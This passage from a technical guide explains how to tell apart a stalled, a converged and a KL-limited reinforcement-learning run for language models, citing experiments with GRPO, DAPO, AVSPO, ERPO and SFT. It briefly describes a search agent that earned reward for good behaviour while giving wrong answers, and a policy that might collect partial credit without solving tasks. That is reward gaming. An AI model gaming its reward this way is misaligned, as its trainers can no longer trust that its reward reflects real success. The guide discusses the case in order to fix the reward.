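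The first two columns below summarise their account. The last column gives the theory's prediction for a prompt whose varied completions all earn the same low reward.

| Sign | Healthy convergence | Local optimum | Stall with varied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rises steadily, then stays at a high level | Stops improving | Flat at a low level |
| Entropy | Falls gradually to a small positive level | Falls rapidly towards zero | Can stay high |
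| Repetition | Grows slowly, then levels off | Rises sharply late in training | Need not change |
| Clip ratio | Stable late in training | Stays high without useful progress | No reward-driven clipping |

Flat reward and falling entropy occur in both healthy convergence and a local optimum, as does some growth in repetition and the clip ratio. Both of these also rose in Wang and colleagues' ASPO runs, but more slowly than under GRPO. These signs therefore differ only in degree between the two cases, and Wang and colleagues' paper sets no thresholds for them. How fast entropy falls is a particularly weak sign, because in Cui and colleagues' runs most of the fall came in the same early steps as most of the improvement.

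The reward level separates the cases better, but judging whether it is "high" requires knowing how high it could go. Wang and colleagues treat GRPO's behaviour as an example of a local optimum. On a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 48.3% to 61.6%, and ASPO reached 65.0%. We know GRPO stopped short because another method did better, which is a headroom test. We could not have measured the 3.4-point gap from the entropy and clipping curves alone.

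These signs also describe a policy that commits too strongly to a few tokens, which is only one way to get stuck. If the policy is stuck because rewards are equal within each group, all the advantages are zero, so the reward pushes no token towards the clipping limit and the clip ratio would look healthy. A persistently high clip ratio suggests that rewards still differ in some groups.

A sudden change in the text is still worth investigating. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its completions had grown until they hit the token limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates around that time had no reward differences to learn from. Clip-Cov is designed to preserve entropy, but it did not prevent this collapse. A log of completion lengths and missing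 answers would have revealed the problem.

### When the KL penalty is what stops the run

With a KL penalty, as noted earlier, a run can converge while its raw rewards still vary. The exact optimum for one prompt shows by how much. The policy maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Treat each probability as a free variable and use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint. Setting the derivative for each completion to zero gives

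$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta=\lambda.$$

Neither $\beta$ nor $\lambda$ depends on the completion. At the optimum, the reward minus the KL term is therefore the same constant, $c=\lambda+\beta$, for every completion. If one completion had a higher adjusted reward than another, moving some probability to it would improve the objective. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

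The raw reward equals $c$ plus the KL term, so it differs between completions wherever the policy has changed their relative probabilities.

Suppose the reference model writes an ordinary completion 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.5:

| | Ordinary completion | Better completion |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.9 |
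| Reference probability × $e^{r/\beta}$ | 1.343 | 0.605 |
| Optimal probability | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| KL term | −0.133 | 0.567 |
| Reward minus KL term | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Training to the optimum raises the mean reward from 0.27 to 0.42 and also raises the raw reward standard deviation from 0.21 to 0.32. About 95% of groups of eight would contain both completions, and the headroom is 0.48. Every measurement based on the raw reward suggests that the policy has more to learn, but it is already at the optimum. Always writing the better completion would earn 0.9 but incur a penalty of 1.15, for a total of −0.25, which is worse than not training.

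Developers can detect this case by logging the adjusted reward. If it is nearly the same for all completions while the raw reward varies, more training with the same penalty won't help. They then have to decide whether they want the policy to stay that close to the reference model.

This test suits methods such as RLOO that don't rescale rewards. GRPO rescales the rewards but not the KL penalty, so the reward counts for more. In this example, with groups of eight and an exact KL gradient, GRPO would converge to writing the better completion about 93% of the time.

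If the raw rewards are all equal, only the KL penalty is left, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. A policy that has settled on one wording would then recover some of the others. This fits the argument, cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), that a KL penalty preserves entropy. The gradient is not zero, but the policy learns nothing about which answers are better. On a prompt that was stalled from the start, the policy may still match the reference model, and then the penalty has no effect either.

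The penalty's pull is also weak once the policy is nearly certain. If the two completions above have equal rewards and the policy writes the ordinary one 99.9% of the time, the penalty raises the other completion's logit by only about 0.002 per unit of time, even though the reference model would write it 10% of the time. If all the samples in a group are the same text, RLOO subtracts the same penalty from every reward, so the advantages are still zero.

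## Interventions that separate the cases

The four measurements give a provisional diagnosis, and changing the run can test it. The test is useful only if a stalled policy and a converged one would respond differently. For example, fine-tuning on better answers should raise the reward a lot if the policy has stalled and hardly at all if it has converged.

A fair test starts the changed run and an unchanged one from the same checkpoint, gives them the same number of completions, and scores both on held-out prompts with the original reward. Without the unchanged run, a plateau that was about to end anyway would make the change look successful. Each version also needs more than one random seed. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, repeated one GRPO set-up with three seeds and found that the results varied more between seeds than between the two reward functions they were comparing.

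### Changing the settings

The easiest changes to try are edits to the configuration file. Razin and colleagues tried three on NarrativeQA, where training stalled most clearly in their 2023 experiments: a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature, and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. For comparison, they also ran SFT before reinforcement learning.

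| Change | Values tried | Training reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Defaults | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Higher learning rate | 10, 100 and 1,000 times the default | 0.012 to 0.053 | 0.012 to 0.048 |
| Higher temperature | 1.5, 2 and 2.5 | 0.044 to 0.077 | 0.088 to 0.118 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01, 0.1 and 1 | 0.011 to 0.080 | 0.013 to 0.113 |
| SFT first | Defaults | 0.537 | 0.544 |

None of the settings beat the default training reward, and the best test result among them, 0.118, is no real improvement on 0.116. A higher learning rate fails because it scales up every prompt's update together. A higher temperature and an entropy bonus make completions more varied, but a language model can write so many texts that the added variety rarely includes a good answer. These settings would also fail to improve a converged policy, so their failure alone doesn't identify a stall. The SFT run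 identifies the stall by showing how much reward was still available.

The smallest learning rate increase tested was tenfold and the lowest raised temperature was 1.5, so the experiment provides little evidence about milder changes.

Larger groups and a moderately higher temperature should work better when the policy already samples the right answer sometimes. Mendi and Bent tried both on a task in which an 8-billion-parameter model reads part of a group conversation, reasons about it, and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking is right at about 13% of the decision points. GRPO with groups of eight and a temperature of 0.8 barely changed the model's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two choices), which was 0.536 before training and 0.520 after. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight attempts earned the same reward.

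They then raised the temperature to 1.0, doubled the group size to 16 and trained for 250 iterations instead of 150. The share of zero-variance groups fell from 94% to about 19%. Most of that fall must have come from the higher temperature or the longer training, because doubling the group size would have lowered the share only to 88% if every prompt had the same pass rate. Yet held-out performance stayed in the same range.

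Lost gradient was therefore probably not what held this model back. With two possible answers, every mixed group contains the right one, so the policy had plenty of successes to learn from. Another run supports this. When Mendi and Bent penalised missed chances to speak more heavily than needless interruptions, the share of chances the model missed fell from 58% to 16%, but the share of moments when it interrupted instead of staying silent rose from 23% to 79%. The reward could clearly change the policy, but the model seemed unable to tell the two kinds of moment apart.

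However, the test changed three settings at once, and its 60 held-out items were too few to detect a small gain. The remaining zero-variance groups may also contain the confident mistakes that matter most.

If a change like this produces more mixed groups and better held-out performance, the policy had been missing rare successes. If it produces more mixed groups without better performance, the plateau probably has another cause. If the groups stay uniform, the result is inconclusive because the policy still has no success to learn from.

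Temperature also affects solved and unsolved prompts differently. Liu and colleagues sampled 2,000 training prompts 16 times each from models already trained with reinforcement learning. On a 3-billion-parameter model, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 cut the share of all-correct groups from 8.7% to 2.8% but raised the share of all-wrong groups from 39.6% to 44.0%, so the total share of zero-variance groups hardly changed. On the 32-billion-parameter model, all-wrong groups rose from 7.0% to 15.2%. The extra randomness mostly made correct answers wrong and seldom produced new correct ones.

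The ERPO method therefore raises the temperature only for prompts that have produced all-correct groups. Each all-correct group raises the temperature for the prompt's next visit by a small step, up to a maximum. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the step was 0.05 and the temperature ranged from 1.0 to 1.4. Once a few answers are wrong, the correct ones can be compared with them.

ERPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 41.8% to 42.8% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.7% to 31.9% on the smaller one. Liu and colleagues give no error bars for these gains, and larger temperature steps cut the smaller model's gain by about half. If ERPO helps, the policy's solutions to its "solved" prompts were fragile. ERPO can't help with prompts that always fail, because it never changes their temperature.

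### Dropping or replacing zero-variance groups

A trainer can also discard zero-variance groups and train on the rest, or replace them through dynamic sampling, as in DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. He et al. compared the two on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 500 training steps and three seeds. The table also includes the untrained model and their own method, AVSPO, which the next subsection explains.

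| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Completions generated, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 86.3% | 60.8% | none |
| GRPO | 65.3% | 65.0% | 1.0 |
| Dropping zero-variance groups | 66.2% | 67.1% | 1.0 |
| DAPO | 65.8% | 68.3% | 1.8 |
| AVSPO | 69.7% | 74.1% | 1.0 |

The dropped groups already have zero advantages, so removing them only gives the other groups more weight in the batch average. The 2.1-point gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that this helps, because it is about 1.5 times the standard deviation between seeds and there were only three seeds.

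DAPO gained 3.3 points on MATH-500 but generated 1.8 times as many completions, because it used only 54.4% of them. Plain GRPO didn't get the extra completions, so training it for longer might have done as well. Dynamic sampling gained little over GRPO in the experiment by Liang and colleagues described earlier.

On GSM8K, every trained model scored at least 16 points below the untrained one. A method that beats GRPO in this comparison may therefore do so partly by limiting damage from training rather than by recovering a lost signal.

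Resampling requires more completions as zero-variance groups become more common. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, logged a GRPO run on the MATH dataset in which 59% of 16,882 training steps had zero reward variance. At that rate, filling a batch with mixed groups takes about 2.4 times as many completions. The share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% late in it. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem doesn't go away with training, but their figure combines all-wrong and all-correct groups, so part of the rise may come from the model answering more prompts correctly on every attempt.

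DAPO can't restart learning on a stalled prompt because it discards the groups such a prompt produces, in which every completion gets the same reward. It does test whether those groups were diluting batches and slowing progress on prompts that still give mixed rewards. If held-out accuracy is higher with DAPO than without it for the same number of completions, dilution was slowing progress. Otherwise, either the policy has little left to learn from the mixed prompts or something else is limiting it.

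### Making a gradient out of equal rewards

AVSPO keeps the zero-variance groups and adds virtual rewards to them. These rewards belong to no completion and affect only the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses to compute advantages. In an all-wrong group, they are positive and at most 0.1, so the real rewards of 0 fall below the mean. In an all-correct group, they lie between 0 and 1, so the real rewards of 1 are above the mean. AVSPO adds virtual rewards only when the batch's ACR is above a threshold, and it adds more as the ACR rises.

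Suppose that in five of the eight groups in a batch, every completion gets the same reward as the others in its group. AVSPO's formula gives each of these five groups seven virtual rewards. Every completion in an all-wrong group gets an advantage of −0.77, and every completion in an all-correct group gets +0.77.

The push is the same for the whole group, so it can't steer the model toward a better completion. In the stalled four-completion example, with D as the only answer a verifier would pass, a group without D pushes A, B and C down, and the softmax shifts a little of their probability to everything else. D's logit rises by about 0.0008. But the logit of a nonsense completion that also had a probability of 0.001 would rise by exactly as much, because no reward distinguishes it from D.

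In tests by He and colleagues on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, AVSPO raised MATH-500 accuracy from 58.6% to 67.2%, averaged over five seeds. Applying it only to all-wrong groups gave 63.2%, and applying it only to all-correct groups gave 60.8%. Because the all-correct version improved accuracy without adding any signal on the prompts the policy was failing, a gain from AVSPO doesn't prove that the run had stalled.

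The reported shares of zero-variance groups are not enough to answer the question. Treating only all-correct groups cut the share of such groups from 15.2% to 4.2%, although a better policy should produce more of them. This may be because the count included the virtual rewards, which made the rewards within a treated group unequal. A more direct check would be to resample the previously all-wrong prompts after training and see whether the policy solves any.

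Liu and colleagues tried a similar idea on all-correct groups. They added one imaginary failure to each group of 16, which gives every correct answer an advantage of +0.25. Average accuracy rose from 30.7% to 32.1% on the 3-billion-parameter model but went from 41.8% to 41.7% on the 7-billion-parameter model. ERPO, which makes the policy produce real failures, reached 42.8% on the larger model. The differences are small, but they fit the view that the policy learns more from real failures than from imaginary ones.

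Other methods vary the update from token to token. Yu and colleagues describe RL-ZVP as building nonzero advantages from the policy's entropy at each token, even when all rewards in the group are equal. Their own method, EP-GRPO, uses how far each token's probability has moved from the reference model. In an all-wrong group, it gives the heaviest penalties to tokens whose probability has risen.

These methods can treat two parts of the same answer differently, which AVSPO can't. But the extra information comes from the policy's own probabilities. Entropy shows where the policy was unsure, and movement from the reference model shows where training has changed it. Neither shows which choice would have led to a right answer. As with AVSPO, a rise in accuracy counts as evidence of a stall only after a check on the all-wrong prompts.

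### Replacing pass-or-fail with partial credit

A graded reward adds information about the completions. Suppose eight programs pass 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 of the ten tests in a suite. A pass-or-fail verifier gives every program 0. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.12, and GRPO gives the best program an advantage of 1.63 and the worst −1.63.

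Rewarding the policy for each test it passes gives it something to learn from, but also changes its target. This only helps if passing more tests leads towards passing all of them, which happened on one family of Manufactoria puzzles but not on another. The original pass rate therefore needs to stay in the log. If it rises along with the graded reward, the pass-or-fail reward was missing differences that mattered. If only the graded reward rises, the policy may just be collecting partial credit.

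In Verma's search agent, the reward held at 0.50 while exact accuracy fell from about 26.8% to 19.9% between steps 500 and 1,000. The reward was a weighted sum of F1 and points for good behaviour, such as basing answers on the retrieved text, avoiding needless searches and using the right format. At step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong, truncated outputs. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

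The agent could earn the behaviour points with a wrong answer. Verma's solution multiplies those points by a gate that depends on correctness:

$$\text{reward}=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\cdot b,$$

where $b$ is the total of the behaviour points and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gate $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. An attempt with a wrong answer and 0.5 behaviour points would earn 0.5 under a plain sum and nothing with the gate. With a perfect answer, it would earn 1.37.

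If every attempt at a stalled prompt has an F1 of 0, the gate gives every attempt a reward of 0, and the group is back to zero variance. Verma acknowledges this and recommends SFT, partial credit or easier tasks before gating. When he removed the behaviour points entirely and trained on F1 alone, the agent searched far more often without becoming more accurate, and he stopped that run at around step 600.

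A graded reward is a good test when the policy's failed attempts differ in quality. If the attempts are nearly identical, they will all get the same partial credit. If they differ only in ways unrelated to success, the reward will vary, but training will push the policy toward those unrelated traits.

### Starting from part of an attempt

For a nearly solved prompt, the missing ingredient is failure. The method that Kim and colleagues used to get more out of such questions, failure-prefix conditioning, makes failures common by starting the policy in the middle of a mistake:

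1. Sample each question 128 times and keep the nearly solved ones, with 121 to 127 right answers.
2. Take one wrong attempt for each question and cut it at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length.
3. Let the policy continue from each opening several times, and keep the opening from which it succeeds closest to half the time.
4. Train on the question followed by that opening, and reward the policy if it still reaches the right answer.

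Training the policy to recover from bad starts on nearly solved questions raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same number of new questions of medium difficulty gave 44.0%, so the bad starts made the nearly solved questions about as useful as new ones.

Finding the failures takes 960,000 completions, since each of the 7,500 questions is sampled 128 times, and testing the openings adds to that. The testing turned out to be optional, since cutting every failed attempt at its halfway point gave 44.3%. Training on the old openings stopped helping after 600 steps, but collecting fresh failures from the improved policy and training for another 600 steps brought the average to 45.0%.

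The trained model did become better at recovering from a wrong start. When Kim and colleagues gave it the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. It also benefited less from the first 30% of a right solution, which raised its accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original. When they mixed in the questions that weren't nearly solved, the average reached only 42.3%. These results all come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and cover only mathematics.

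If training the policy to continue from the openings of failed responses improves held-out accuracy, the policy had converged on the questions but still had trouble correcting its mistakes. If accuracy doesn't improve, the obvious next step is to try harder questions.

The reverse approach suits prompts where every attempt fails. Kim and colleagues cite two methods, BREAD and POPE, that give the policy part of a correct solution as a hint during training so that it sometimes succeeds. They say the gains carry over to prompts without hints. This transfer is the real test of the method, because a policy that succeeds only with a hint has learned only to finish solutions that were started for it.

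### Fine-tuning on good examples

SFT is usually the most expensive change because someone has to supply the examples, but it is also the most direct. On NarrativeQA, SFT alone brought the training reward to 0.493, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.537.

Razin and colleagues then reduced the SFT phase to see how much of it was necessary. With 40% of the usual steps and labelled answers for only 1% of the inputs, the model still reached 96% of the training reward it reached after full SFT. Far fewer inputs had a small reward spread after this short phase. Apparently, SFT only had to make good answers likely enough for rewards to vary, and the model could then learn much of the rest of the task through reinforcement learning.

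Those models were small and had no SFT before the experiment. The policy in a modern RLHF run has already been through SFT, so the equivalent change is a second round on the stalled prompts. There is little evidence from larger models, and some of it is discouraging. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter model on the right decisions without any reasoning. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.096 to 0.620 when it answered directly, but fell from 0.536 to 0.367 when it reasoned first.

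They also fine-tuned the model on its own reasoning, keeping only attempts that ended in the right decision. Macro-F1 fell to 0.455, even though the training and test data had the same proportion of speaking and silent moments. As they point out, such examples come only from cases the model can already handle. For a stalled prompt, the examples have to come from somewhere other than the policy's ordinary samples.

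Too much SFT can also leave the policy with very low entropy, as in the previous section's model, which had 5.8 epochs. This is a reason to start with a short SFT phase and measure the reward spread before adding more.

A higher reward straight after SFT shows only that better completions existed, which the headroom test should already have established. If rewards vary within each prompt once reinforcement learning resumes, and the mean climbs on held-out prompts, equal rewards were probably what had stalled training. If the mean stays flat even though rewards vary, the cause is something else, such as the KL penalty. A gain limited to the prompts used for SFT suggests that the policy has memorised the examples.

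### From measurements to a decision

The table below gives a diagnosis and an action based on the four measurements. It applies to individual prompts, so most runs will need more than one row. "Narrow" means the policy's completions for a prompt earn nearly equal rewards.

| Reward spread | Better completions | Blind comparison | Text | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Any result | Any result | Varied | Equal rewards are not the obstacle | Check the KL-adjusted reward, the learning rate and the accuracy of the reward |
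| Narrow | None; reward is near the ceiling | Judges see no difference | Varied or near-identical | Converged | Stop, or use harder prompts or failed openings |
| Narrow | Clearly higher scores exist | Judges see little difference between the policy's answers | Varied | Stalled | Try partial credit, then hints or SFT |
| Narrow | Clearly higher scores exist | Judges see little difference between the policy's answers | Near-identical | Stalled | Use hints or SFT with outside examples |
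| Narrow | Better answers exist but score no higher | Judges agree on a winner that the scores miss | Varied | Insensitive reward | Repair the reward, then measure again |
| Narrow | Nobody has found one; reward is low | Judges see no difference | Varied or near-identical | Undecided | Check the answer key, then set the prompt aside |

Run A, with its mean reward of 0.62, needs at least three rows. If the verifier is sound, the run has converged on the 500 prompts it always solves. Of the 260 it never solves, suppose that a stronger model passes 150, a label check finds wrong answer keys for 60, and nobody can solve the other 50. The run has stalled on the 150, and hints or SFT on them could add up to 0.15 to the mean reward. The 60 need new keys, and the 50 remain undecided.

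The 240 prompts that run A solves half the time have a wide spread, so they belong in the top row. Dynamic sampling would fill the batches with these prompts alone, but it would need about 4.2 times the usual number of completions because 76% of groups are uniform. The second probe suggested earlier is a first step that takes less compute.

In run B, only 2% of groups are uniform, so larger groups, dynamic sampling and virtual rewards would change almost nothing. The quickest check is to test the verifier on known right and wrong answers. If it marks them correctly, the next tests are short runs from the same checkpoint with a weaker KL penalty or a different learning rate.

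Almost every completion in run C scored close to 0.62, but the stronger model's answers scored clearly higher on 31 of the 50 prompts sampled. If someone reads those answers and confirms that they are better, the policy has stalled on roughly 62% of its prompts. The stronger model can then supply the SFT examples. The NarrativeQA result suggests starting with a small number, with some prompts held back for testing. If the policy's answers vary, a finer-grained reward is worth trying before SFT.

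The 12 near-ties in run C need the blind comparison described earlier. If people prefer the stronger model's answers, the reward model needs to be fixed before any SFT on those prompts, because reinforcement learning with the current reward model would not reinforce the improvement.
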